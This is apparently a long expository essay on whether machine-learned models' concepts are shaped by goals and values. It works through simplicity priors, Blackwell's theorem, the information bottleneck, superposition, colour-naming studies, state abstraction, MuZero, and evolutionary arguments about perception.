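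The designers made other choices for different reasons, often convenience. They wanted few misread digits, but the number of misread digits is a poor guide for training, because a tiny change to the network usually leaves it the same. They minimised the squared error of the network's ten outputs instead. They also had to choose the random starting weights and the mathematical function that each unit computes. Sterkenburg borrows the philosopher Wendy Parker's term "epistemically unforced" for such choices, which the aim of accuracy permits but does not require.

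Whether this makes the network value-laden depends on how broadly we define "value". Sterkenburg leaves open whether practical considerations belong with ethical and social values. If every practical standard counts as a non-epistemic value, then values certainly entered the design. But a formula chosen because it is easy to compute does not obviously favour anybody's ends, though it might do so by accident. For example, squared error doesn't depend on a digit's place in the postcode, although misreading the first digit can send a letter to the wrong part of the country, while misreading the last may only send it to the next town.

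### The appeal to simplicity

Perhaps learning needs little more than one epistemic assumption, that the world is simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are far simpler than random data and that neural networks also favour simple patterns. Like Lattimore and Hutter, they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data.

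In one experiment, they used trained networks to compress the labels of data sets. Random labels cannot be compressed much, but for most of the tables they tried, and for two standard collections of photographs, the network and the corrections to its errors together took up much less space than the labels. They also turned tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into images, with one pixel per column, and gave them to a small network designed for photographs. The network still predicted well, although neighbouring pixels had no special connection.

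Language models showed a similar preference. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. For example, the sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 has a short formula, (2 + i) × i, where i is the position counted from zero. Untrained copies of the smaller GPT-2 also favoured repetitive sequences, so training on human text cannot fully explain the preference.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that even choosing a network needs little human judgement. They calculate that an engineer could test 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and pick the one with the lowest error. With a probability above 99%, that model's error on new examples of the same kind would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the test.

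All this is good evidence against the idea that each problem needs a bias tailored to somebody's purpose. It is weaker evidence about where the problems come from. Companies record advertising clicks because they want to sell advertising, and people tend to publish data sets in which they expect to find a pattern. A preference for simplicity helps explain how a network gets from such examples to a rule, but not why the examples were about clicks.

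The meaning of "simple" is also unclear. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses later work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that networks with randomly chosen weights tend to compute simple functions. It objects that any predictor favours what is simple by some measure of description length, so a bias towards simplicity is informative only once someone has specified the measure. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping a network's weights small already amounts to a strong preference for short programs. But it concedes that, on finite data, one could choose a programming language to fit any measure of simplicity.

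### What the constant leaves open

The usual defence is the theorem that a change of language matters only up to a constant, which *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) states for any two universal machines U and V, idealised computers that can run every program. Some constant c, which depends on the machines, satisfies

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

for every string x, where K is its complexity on the machine in question. The reason is that a fixed program can translate from one machine's language into the other's, so switching machines never costs more than the length of the translator. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Andrei Kolmogorov's hope that reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* practically well defined.

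Many concepts, though, would take fewer than a few hundred bits to define. In Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that gives simpler hypotheses more initial weight, each extra bit halves the weight, so a 300-bit difference changes it by a factor of 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a "natural" machine, on which a string of zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the reverse is true. After a run of zeros, users of the two machines may make different predictions about what comes next.

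Defenders answer that the difference disappears as data accumulate. Each time one hypothesis gives the observed outcome a probability of 1 and its rival gives it 1/2, the odds double in favour of the first, so 300 such observations cancel out a 300-bit difference. This works only if the hypotheses predict different observations. The green and grue hypotheses make the same predictions until 2030, and the two models of the coin give every sequence of flips the same probability.

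The constant therefore doesn't settle the cases that matter most for ontology, where different concepts fit the same observations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of machine an outstanding problem and shows that it is equivalent to choosing an encoding scheme. An encoding scheme determines what has a short description, so choosing one is close to choosing basic concepts. But the mathematics doesn't require anyone to make this choice on ethical or political grounds. Using the gruesome machine would give someone odd expectations without making their goals unusual.

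### From open choices to values

If the evidence does not settle a choice, it does not follow that values do, because a belief about insects, a convenient formula or the random numbers with which training starts can also settle it. Still, real learners depend on some choices that neither the evidence nor the aim of accuracy forces, and people's goals can influence these choices.

Finding a goal somewhere in a model's history is not enough to show that goals did so in a particular case. Sterkenburg takes this point from the philosopher Zina Ward, who observes that values are among the causes of all science, since somebody had to think each project worth doing. The same is true of any trained network. The cooperative's model exists because the cooperative wanted better wheat forecasts, so that wish in a sense caused every concept in the model, including any that a conservation group's model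 would also have learned.

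## What decides which details a limited model keeps?

For simple summaries, we can work out by hand whether learners with the same evidence but different goals should keep the same details. The answer depends mainly on how much they can store.

### A summary that suits everybody

The order of past flips doesn't help to forecast future flips of the coin with the unknown bias. After h heads and t tails, the bias model and the urn model both give heads a probability of (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) on the next flip, and every longer forecast also depends only on h and t. These two counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that predicts future flips as well as the full record does. They are also minimal, because discarding any more information would make some forecast worse.

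A minimal sufficient statistic is unique apart from its labels. Suppose two records belong to the same group if they lead to the same forecasts about everything that could happen next. A summary that merges two groups makes some forecast worse, and one that splits a group uses space on a distinction that doesn't affect any forecast. Only the original grouping avoids both problems, so two learners that find it can differ only in how they label the groups. For a series of coin flips, one learner might store the numbers of heads and tails, and another the number of flips and the share of heads.

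Goals play no part in this. A gambler who bets on heads needs the same two numbers as one who bets on tails. The bias model and the urn model also use the same numbers, though they describe the coin quite differently.

A coin offers very little to predict, but almost every detail of a field of plants would help predict some later observation, even if only a close-up photograph of that detail. A summary that could predict every observation would therefore need to be nearly as detailed as the field itself. Real models have to discard details that matter to some forecast.

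### Choosing between incomplete summaries

One summary is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, by merging categories or adding noise. For example, a summary that records only "milkweed" is a garbling of one that records whether the plant is common or narrowleaf milkweed. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that one summary gives every decision-maker at least as high an expected utility as another, whatever their utility function and prior beliefs, exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) sets out Blackwell's theorem in full.

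If one summary is a garbled version of another, the original is at least as useful to everyone, because anyone who has it can garble it themselves and then do whatever they would have done with the worse one. It is harder to prove that if neither summary is a garbling of the other, each is strictly better for somebody. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly describes Blackwell's theorem as an objective criterion for when more information is unambiguously better.

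*Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (2019) points out that the criterion ranks only some pairs. It doesn't help when the limit is a fixed number of categories. Suppose a model can sort plants into exactly eight categories. One sorting is a garbling of another only if it can be made by merging the other's categories, but merging any of the eight would leave fewer than eight. So for any two sortings that differ in more than the names of their categories, some decision favours the first and another favours the second.

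A smaller case shows how the decision settles the matter. An agent comes across plants that are edible or not (A) and wet or dry (B). All four combinations are equally common, and the agent can remember only one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Later it has to decide whether to eat each plant and whether to use it as kindling. Acting rightly on A pays w and acting rightly on B pays 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. An agent that remembers A always gets the first payment and gets the second half the time, by guessing, so on average it earns

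w + (1 − w)/2 = (1 + w)/2

An agent that remembers B earns (1 − w) + w/2 = (2 − w)/2. Remembering A is therefore better only if w is above 1/2. A third agent might remember whether the plant is "matched", meaning either edible and dry or inedible and wet.

| Payment for A (w) | Remember A | Remember B | Remember "matched" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
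| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Each agent keeps one bit of information out of two, and the plants are the same in every row. The best concept changes only because the payments change, which makes this a case of value-dependent selection. Remembering "matched" does no better than guessing here, but it would be the best choice if somebody paid only for matched plants.

Nor is it always best to keep the summary that carries the most information. Rauh and colleagues constructed a counterexample, which we can restate with plants. An agent earns 1 for cooking lambsquarters and 1 for leaving milkweed to the caterpillars, but nothing it does with wheat makes any difference. It can use one of two tests, each of which turns a strip of paper red or green:

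| Plant | Share of plants | Test 1 turns red | Test 2 turns red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 3/8 | 2/3 of the time | always |
| Lambsquarters | 3/8 | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time |
| Milkweed | 1/4 | never | never |

Test 2 gives about 0.66 bits of information about which plant it is, and test 1 gives only 0.31. With either test, no policy beats cooking the plant if the result is red and leaving it alone if the result is green. That policy earns 1/2 on average with test 1 but only 3/8 with test 2, because much of the information from test 2 is about wheat.

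### Where the stakes enter

Engineers who compress sound and pictures face the same choice, and Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory describes it in general. Let X be the situation and X̃ the summary. A distortion measure d(x, x̃) scores how bad it is to be left with x̃ when the truth is x. The theory then asks how few bits can keep the average distortion within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X; X̃), over all summaries with average d(X, X̃) ≤ D

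Here I(X; X̃) is the mutual information, the number of bits the summary carries about the situation. In the two-bit example, the distortion would be w for a mistake about A plus 1 − w for a mistake about B. For an agent trained by reward, d could come from the reward.

Shannon's theory covers long runs of cases compressed together, which lets a model record a distinction partially instead of fully or not at all. With one bit per plant and w = 0.9, the best code under the formula gets edibility wrong about 0.6% of the time and wetness about 36% of the time. It scores slightly higher than remembering edibility alone (0.958 against 0.95). If w is 0.1, the two error rates swap. Stakes can therefore determine how accurately a model records a distinction, as well as whether it records it at all.

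The theory has no advice about where d should come from. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, regarded this as its main problem, since the distortion measure determines which features count and choosing one arbitrarily is "an arbitrary feature selection". Their own method replaces the distortion measure with a second variable, Y, that the summary should help to predict. It looks for the summary that minimises

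I(X̃; X) − β I(X̃; Y)

The first term is the size of the summary, and the second is how much information it gives about Y. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When β is 0, the best summary puts everything in one category, and as β grows, it makes finer distinctions. It follows mathematically that a summary's distortion is the gap between the forecast of Y based on the summary and the forecast based on the full data.

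Somebody still has to choose Y. Tishby and colleagues give the example of a speech recording, where Y could be the words spoken or the speaker's identity. Choosing the words tends to discard the voice, and choosing the identity tends to discard the words. In our example, the agent remembers edibility if Y is A and wetness if Y is B. If Y is both together, the method gives neither priority.

### Training on prediction alone

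Many world models are trained only to predict what comes next, with no payments like w. Language models usually train on log loss. If the network gave probability p to the word that followed, its penalty is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 10 bits when p is 1/1024. For a given p, the penalty is the same whether the text is about poison or paint.

Under log loss, we can calculate exactly how much a small model must give up. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) considers prediction tasks that depend only on which of several groups an input belongs to. It proves that the fewest bits needed to avoid any added loss equal the entropy of the groups, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one. Each bit below this minimum adds one bit of loss. For example, eight equally common groups need three bits, so a model with room for two must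 accept one bit of loss, but the formula doesn't determine which distinction the model gives up.

The training data can determine which details a limited model keeps. Suppose that a share r of the sentences in a training set reveal whether a plant is edible, and the rest reveal whether it is wet. A network that can store only one fact about each plant saves r bits per sentence by storing edibility and 1 − r by storing wetness, so r now determines which fact is worth storing, as w did before. Nobody has assigned a value to edibility, but people wrote and selected the sentences, and their choices set r. *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) proves that every compression problem of a standard type, whatever its distortion measure, has an equivalent under log loss. Using log loss therefore doesn't guarantee neutrality, because values may be built into the choice of what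 the model has to predict.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested how the mixture of training data affects what language models retain. They invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed their biographies into ordinary web text. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on this mixture and asked them to complete sentences about these people. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when biographies made up 25% of the data or less, and improved steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million people, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the data and reached 80% when they made up 40%.

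More training barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the data, the smaller model had still memorised almost none of them after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the network to someone packing a knapsack. Each unit of capacity goes wherever it reduces the total loss most, and below the threshold that is always the web text. This also explains why the models memorised more biographies when the data included fewer people but the biographies' share stayed fixed, since each fact then came up more often.

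Invented birthdays are arbitrary facts, not concepts, but similar thresholds appeared when models had to learn to calculate the slope of a line. The thresholds also fall as models grow, so a large model may keep what a small one drops. Still, these results are fairly direct evidence that the mix of training data can decide what a model retains. Developers choose that mix partly for practical reasons, such as adding code or mathematics to make a model good at them.

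Under log loss, correlations between properties count as well as frequency. In our example A and B are independent of each other and of everything else, but real properties often come in clusters. If edible plants also differed from inedible ones in smell, leaves and insect visitors, while wetness went with nothing else, recording edibility would help a predictor even if nobody ever ate a plant. Research on natural latents tries to develop this idea into a theory of concepts that do not depend on a goal.

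### Packing features into a small network

Before these experiments with language models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had studied the same competition for space in networks small enough to understand completely. A feature, in this research, is a recognisable property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its internal activity. The team, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, gave a network a list of n numbers, one for each feature, and made it squeeze them into m < n numbers and then reconstruct the list. Each feature i had an importance Iᵢ, which the researchers set by hand, and training minimised the weighted error

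L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where xᵢ is the true value and xᵢ′ the reconstruction. In one experiment there were 20 features and 5 internal dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave one dimension to each of the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen, for which it always produced the average value.

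The network stored more features when they were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero. It can fit two features into one dimension by recording one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. This fails only when both are present at once, which happens 1% of the time if each is independently present 10% of the time. Elhage and colleagues call this sharing of dimensions superposition. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept four features in opposite pairs and dropped the fifth when each was absent 80% of the time. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

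A feature's fate depends on two terms, which are easiest to see in an approximation for a purely linear network:

L ≈ Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i, and the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. Importance multiplies both terms. When the team varied the importance of one feature from a tenth to ten times that of another, the best solution switched abruptly between dropping the feature, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own.

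A network keeps what its loss function rewards, and here the researchers set the importance weights by hand. Later papers suggest what might correspond to those weights in a real network. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), a feature's frequency in the data replaces the hand-set weight. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) defines importance as a feature's value for reducing loss, which reflects its frequency, how much it helps to predict, and its relevance to the task. Frequency and predictive value could come from the world alone, but relevance to the task depends on what somebody wants done.

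Superposition lets a network store many features, but the models that Gu and colleagues trained still ran out of room. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a network can store and read out linearly grows exponentially with the number of its neurons. But the network may not use every feature that an outside observer can read out. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an observer can read out whether two features are both present even from a random network, and that nobody yet has a capacity bound for the features that computations across many layers rely on.

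### Colour words

Human languages offer a natural experiment, because people with similar eyes have divided the same colours into words in many different ways. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies name 330 coloured chips. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) applied the bottleneck method to these languages and American English to test whether their colour vocabularies are efficient summaries. The summary was the word, and Y was the colour the speaker had in mind, blurred to match the limits of human colour vision.

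All the languages came close to the theoretical limit, with an average shortfall of 0.18 on the team's measure, against 0.70 for a rival theory that measured complexity by counting colour terms. The vocabularies also looked much like the theoretically best ones, which differed from one another only in the value of β. The calculation used the same estimate of how often speakers need each colour for every language, so the theory explained much of the variety without assuming that different communities need different colours.

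Many different vocabularies are efficient, however. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial colour vocabularies by placing the category centres at random. All of them were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than the real languages. But 38% were unlike any language in the survey, so something besides efficiency must have steered people away from these.

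Some vocabularies may simply be easier to pass on. Carlsson and colleagues simulated generations of neural networks that learned colour words from their predecessors, used them in a guessing game and taught them to their successors. The resulting vocabularies were efficient and resembled human ones more closely than the random vocabularies did. If that is the whole explanation, the choice among efficient vocabularies depends little on what people care about.

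Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, argued instead that people develop precise words for the colours they need to talk about. They asked speakers of English, Bolivian Spanish and Tsimane' to name the colours of 80 chips. The Tsimane' farm, hunt and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. The researchers then calculated how uncertain a listener would be about which chip a speaker meant after hearing the colour word. The average was 3.80 bits in English and 4.88 in Tsimane', roughly equivalent to choosing among 14 chips in English and 29 in Tsimane'. In all three languages, and across the World Color Survey, speakers communicated reds and yellows more precisely than blues and greens.

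The team compared this with 20,000 photographs in which other people had marked the main objects. The objects tended to have warm colours and the backgrounds cool ones, and speakers generally named the colours typical of objects most precisely. In another task, Tsimane' speakers used colour words more readily to tell apart manufactured things, such as two cups, than to tell apart fruit and vegetables. This fits the idea that colour words become more useful where people make objects that differ only in colour. But Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, since fruit may have evolved warm colours because primates notice them.

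A reanalysis, *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), weakened one part of this argument and strengthened another. Zaslavsky and colleagues built artificial vocabularies by grouping the 80 chips only by how similar they look. These vocabularies also favoured warm colours, so human vision could produce that pattern without any special need. The team then used a result from information theory, which shows that if a vocabulary conveys as much information as it can, how often people need a colour is exactly related to how precisely they name it. The need that Gibson and colleagues had estimated from photographs fitted this relation fairly well (a correlation of 0.83), while an estimate based on visual similarity alone fitted it poorly (0.32). They concluded that both perception and need shape colour words.

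The evidence for need is indirect, since it assumes that people talk about the objects in photographs more than the backgrounds. It also starts from a map of how colours look to human eyes, and other subjects have no such map. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) criticizes bottleneck studies of other vocabularies for often making ad hoc choices where they would need one.

Zaslavsky and colleagues also distinguish how often a colour appears in the world from how often people have to mention it. They suggest that our eyes have adapted to the first and our languages to the second. The same difference should matter for a network trained only to predict. In photographs of a summer landscape, most pixels may be green or blue, but someone describing the scene in writing might mention only the red tractor.

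## Do systems trained to act build their goals into their concepts?

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores the results. Training makes actions that earn more reward more likely. The agent is therefore trained towards a goal from the start, whereas a network trained on text is exposed to goals only through what people wrote. Training an agent on one narrow goal does little to teach it concepts that are useful only for other goals, but theorems and simulations suggest that this limitation matters less as the agent's goals become more varied.

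### Which states can merge

Researchers describe the agent's surroundings as a set of states. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. State abstraction means grouping states without losing anything important. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) points out that methods differ mainly in what they treat as important.

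Bisimulation is one of the strictest methods for grouping states. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as belonging together if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving into each group. For a robot that clears dirty dishes, *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) suggests a grouping that tracks where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignores the wallpaper.

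Changing the reward can change the groups. Suppose a robot tends a plot that holds one plant, which is either milkweed or lambsquarters and either a seedling or fully grown. If the robot waits, a seedling grows up and a grown plant stays as it is. If the robot clears the plot, a new seedling appears, equally likely to be either species.

A farmer gives the robot a reward of 1 for clearing any grown plant. Clearing either kind of grown plant earns the same reward and leads to a seedling, so the two merge into one concept. The two kinds of seedling also merge, since neither earns anything and both turn into grown plants. This robot needs the concepts "seedling" and "grown", but no concept of species.

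Suppose a conservationist instead gives the robot a reward of 1 for each step it waits beside a grown milkweed. Grown milkweed now has to be its own group, and so does the milkweed seedling, because it becomes valuable if the robot waits. Lambsquarters seedlings and grown lambsquarters merge into one group, because neither brings any reward, both stay lambsquarters if the robot waits, and clearing either one gives the same 50% chance of milkweed.

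| What earns a reward | Groups of states |
|---|---|
| Clearing any grown plant | seedlings / grown plants |
| Waiting beside grown milkweed | milkweed seedling / grown milkweed / all lambsquarters |
| Nothing | all four states together |

The plants behave identically in every row. Neither robot could get its categories by merging the other's, so in Blackwell's terms neither summary is a garbling of the other. A robot's categories also depend on the actions available to it. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* considers groupings relative to a set of skills, which are multi-step courses of action. If the farmer's robot lost its blade, it could never earn anything, and all four states would merge into one category.

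### Leaving the reward out

An abstraction that doesn't depend on goals still needs more than transitions to distinguish states. Bisimulation began without rewards, in the study of computer processes in the early 1980s, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) recounts. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) treats both rewards and labels, which are facts attached to states, as optional conditions. But dropping both gives the last row of the table, where the states can all merge because every action leads from every state to some state or other.

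*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a neural network trained only to predict its own next abstract state can make perfect predictions by representing every situation as zero. The paper proposes a training method that avoids this collapse, with or without rewards.

Many world models avoid building a goal into their concepts by learning to reconstruct what a camera saw. A camera that records both species and height would keep all four of our states apart. One that records only height would produce the farmer's two groups, even if the robot received no reward. The sensors, rather than the reward, then determine which states are grouped together. A detailed camera favours no particular goal, but a model that must reproduce its pictures has to use capacity on irrelevant details such as wallpaper.

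*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) presents a method meant to drop such irrelevant details. The method trains an internal state to contain everything needed to predict the current reward, and to predict the next internal state as well as the full history would. The state doesn't need to include wallpaper that affects neither prediction.

Exact bisimulation is also very sensitive to small changes. If the reward for clearing a grown milkweed were 1.001 instead of 1, the farmer's robot would have to keep all four states separate. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to measure the distance between two states by adding the difference in their rewards to the distance between the states they lead to. The states for the two grown plants would then be very close but not identical.

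### Models that are good enough for planning

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers should build a model's intended use into it. They consider agents that plan with a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function, which estimates how much future reward each state promises. A Bellman update revises that estimate by looking one step ahead:

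new v(s) = average of [r + γ v(s′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The average is over the actions the policy might choose and the next states the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions if they produce the same update for every combination of policy and value function from those sets.

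A model can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose the farmer's robot assigns a value of 3 to both milkweed and lambsquarters seedlings. In the true model, each species comes up with probability 1/2 after the plot is cleared, so the average value of the next state is 3. The average is also 3 in a false model where milkweed always comes up. If we add a second value function that assigns 5 to milkweed seedlings and 1 to lambsquarters seedlings, its average is 3 in the true model but 5 in the false one, so the false model now fails the test.

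Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models can only shrink as the set of policies and value functions grows. With all policies and all value functions, only the true model remains, or no model if the agent cannot represent the true one. They also calculate how quickly the set shrinks. Our plot has four states and two actions, so a model of how it changes has 24 free numbers, three for each combination of state and action. With two independent policies and k independent value functions, at most 4(8 − 2k) of these remain free. That leaves at most 16 with two value functions, 8 with three and none with four.

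A value function rules out further models only if it is independent of the others, meaning that it is not a weighted sum of them. A thousand similar goals may therefore constrain a model less than four very different ones.

Limited capacity strengthens the engineering case for building a system's goal into its model. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is too simple to represent its environment exactly, fitting it as closely as possible to observed transitions can miss a version that would have been perfect for planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that conventional training may devote effort to irrelevant parts of the environment.

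### MuZero and its successors

DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero is the best-known case. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) reports that it matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without a built-in simulator of the rules, and that it outperformed agents without models on Atari games. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how it works. One part turns observations into an internal state. Another predicts the next internal state and the reward for a possible move, and a third estimates the value of a state and suggests moves. MuZero searches through many possible sequences of moves and uses the results as targets for further training.

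*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that only rewards, values and policies enter MuZero's loss, so its model of transitions has no explicit target. MuZero isn't trained to reconstruct the board or the screen either. The network might still record a pattern on an Atari screen that never affects the score, but only by accident, because nothing in the training encourages it.

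All three senses of "encodes values" apply to MuZero. The reward affected which distinctions it learned, its value estimates contain information about what earns reward, and its search makes it tend to choose moves that score well. The three senses are easy to confuse in a system like this because they all depend on the same reward.

MuZero's policy also affects how accurate its model is. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compared the model's value predictions for different sequences of actions and found larger errors for sequences the policy was less likely to choose. A new goal that required actions the policy rarely chose would therefore depend on the model's less accurate predictions.

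Later systems have added other training signals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes EfficientZero, which used a self-supervised consistency objective to help it learn Atari games from limited data. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) introduces COMET, which divides its internal state into slots for separate objects and adds a loss for predicting the next state to the losses for reward, policy and value. These added signals are not computed from the reward, so they could preserve distinctions that the current goal doesn't need. But COMET's extra loss applies to internal states, so it doesn't train the network to predict details that those states never included.

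### Does evolution favour useful fictions?

Natural selection also produces systems that act, and it rewards them only for surviving and reproducing. *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?* (Angelucci, Fano and colleagues, 2023) describes the mainstream view that selection has nevertheless made perception largely accurate. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators disagree. Their interface theory compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons help people use the machine by hiding its circuits. *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* (Hoffman, Singh and Mark) reports evolutionary games in which perception tuned to fitness can drive accurate perception to extinction.

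The group later turned from simulations to theorems. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, give an example with three foods and two sensory signals, which we can call a sweet smell and a sour smell:

| Food | Share of food | Fitness gained | Smells sweet | Smells sour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 of the time | 3/4 of the time |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 of the time | 1/4 of the time |
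| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 of the time | 3/4 of the time |

An animal that follows the "Truth" strategy works out which food is most likely behind each smell. A sweet smell most likely means B and a sour one most likely means C, so it chooses the sweet smell and gains 5 on average. An animal that follows the "Fitness-only" strategy compares the average payoffs directly and chooses the sour smell, which yields 6.6 on average because it sometimes leads to A.

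Their theorem states that, over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with probability at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of perceptual states. This lower bound is 7/9 for ten states and 97/99 for a hundred. The proof treats the two strategies' favourite options as unrelated, although both depend on the same payoffs, so the exact figures are doubtful.

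Both animals have the same senses, but the Truth animal loses because it discards everything except the likeliest food before it considers the payoffs. If it had kept the probabilities of all three foods, it would have chosen the sour smell too, so the example doesn't show that an accurate model of the world is a disadvantage. The Fitness-only animal needs those same probabilities, or results calculated from them, to get 6.6.

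Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* because their argument concerns the payoffs themselves. Too little oxygen is fatal and so is too much, so an animal that sees only "safe" and "dangerous" may do well even though it groups the two extremes together. Its perception does not preserve the order from less to more. They prove that payoff functions that do preserve order become vanishingly rare as the numbers of world states and payoff values grow. With ten amounts of a resource and three levels of payoff, for example, only about 110 of the 58,025 functions that reach the top payoff preserve it. They prove similar results for structures involved in symmetry, rotation and probability.

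These results give every payoff function equal weight, much as the no-free-lunch theorem gives every labelling equal weight. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the only unbiased choice. But most of the functions counted are jagged, and these are probably uncommon in nature, since neighbouring amounts of oxygen or salt usually have similar effects on a body. Functions with a single peak are common, though, and one is enough for the argument to hold for a creature with only one need.

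### Many goals and one set of senses

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues reply that most creatures have several needs. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. When laying eggs, the frog can treat very salty and very fresh pools alike. But if it also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, grouping those pools together will mislead it when it is hungry.

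Berke and colleagues tested the idea with the same kind of evolutionary simulation as Hoffman's group. Each agent saw 11 amounts of a resource in only two colours, red and green. Its perception counted as accurate if it preserved order, for example by showing amounts 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green. In every round the agent knew which payoff function applied and chose the colour with the higher expected payoff, but it could not change which colour each amount appeared in. Agents that earned more had more offspring, with occasional mutations. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of payoff functions, each lasting 1,500 generations.

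Accurate perception became the most common strategy in only 8% of the simulations with one payoff function, which largely reproduces the interface theorists' result. That share rose to 12% with five functions, to over half with 200, and to 97% with 2,000. Accurate strategies won even though they made up only about 1% of the possible ones and most mutations led away from them.

The variety of payoff functions mattered more than their number. In further simulations with two payoff functions, accurate perception won only 10% of the time when the functions were nearly identical, 91% when they overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth. This agrees with value equivalence, where only independent value functions narrow the set of models.

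Prakash, Stephens and colleagues had anticipated an objection about changing payoffs. They answered that their theorem holds at every moment because both strategies always face the same fitness function. But the theorem compares two ways of using a fixed set of senses, whereas Berke and colleagues ask which senses would evolve to serve many goals.

The reply assumes that an animal's current goal cannot alter how things look, which some psychologists dispute. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that if perception has more dimensions than there are tasks, each dimension could specialise in one task, and that a dung beetle may have few enough goals for the interface theory to fit. "Accurate" is also a modest standard here, since a creature that sees only two colours still cannot tell most of the amounts apart. The winning strategies mostly divided the range near the middle, but the peaks of the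 payoff functions were spread evenly across it. If most tasks had depended on small amounts, the best dividing line would presumably have been lower, so a large collection of goals can affect a summary even if no single goal does.

### Recovering a model from behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. The theorem applies even to agents whose designers never gave them a separate world model. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and that transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent receives a goal along with its observations and always responds to the same situation in the same way.

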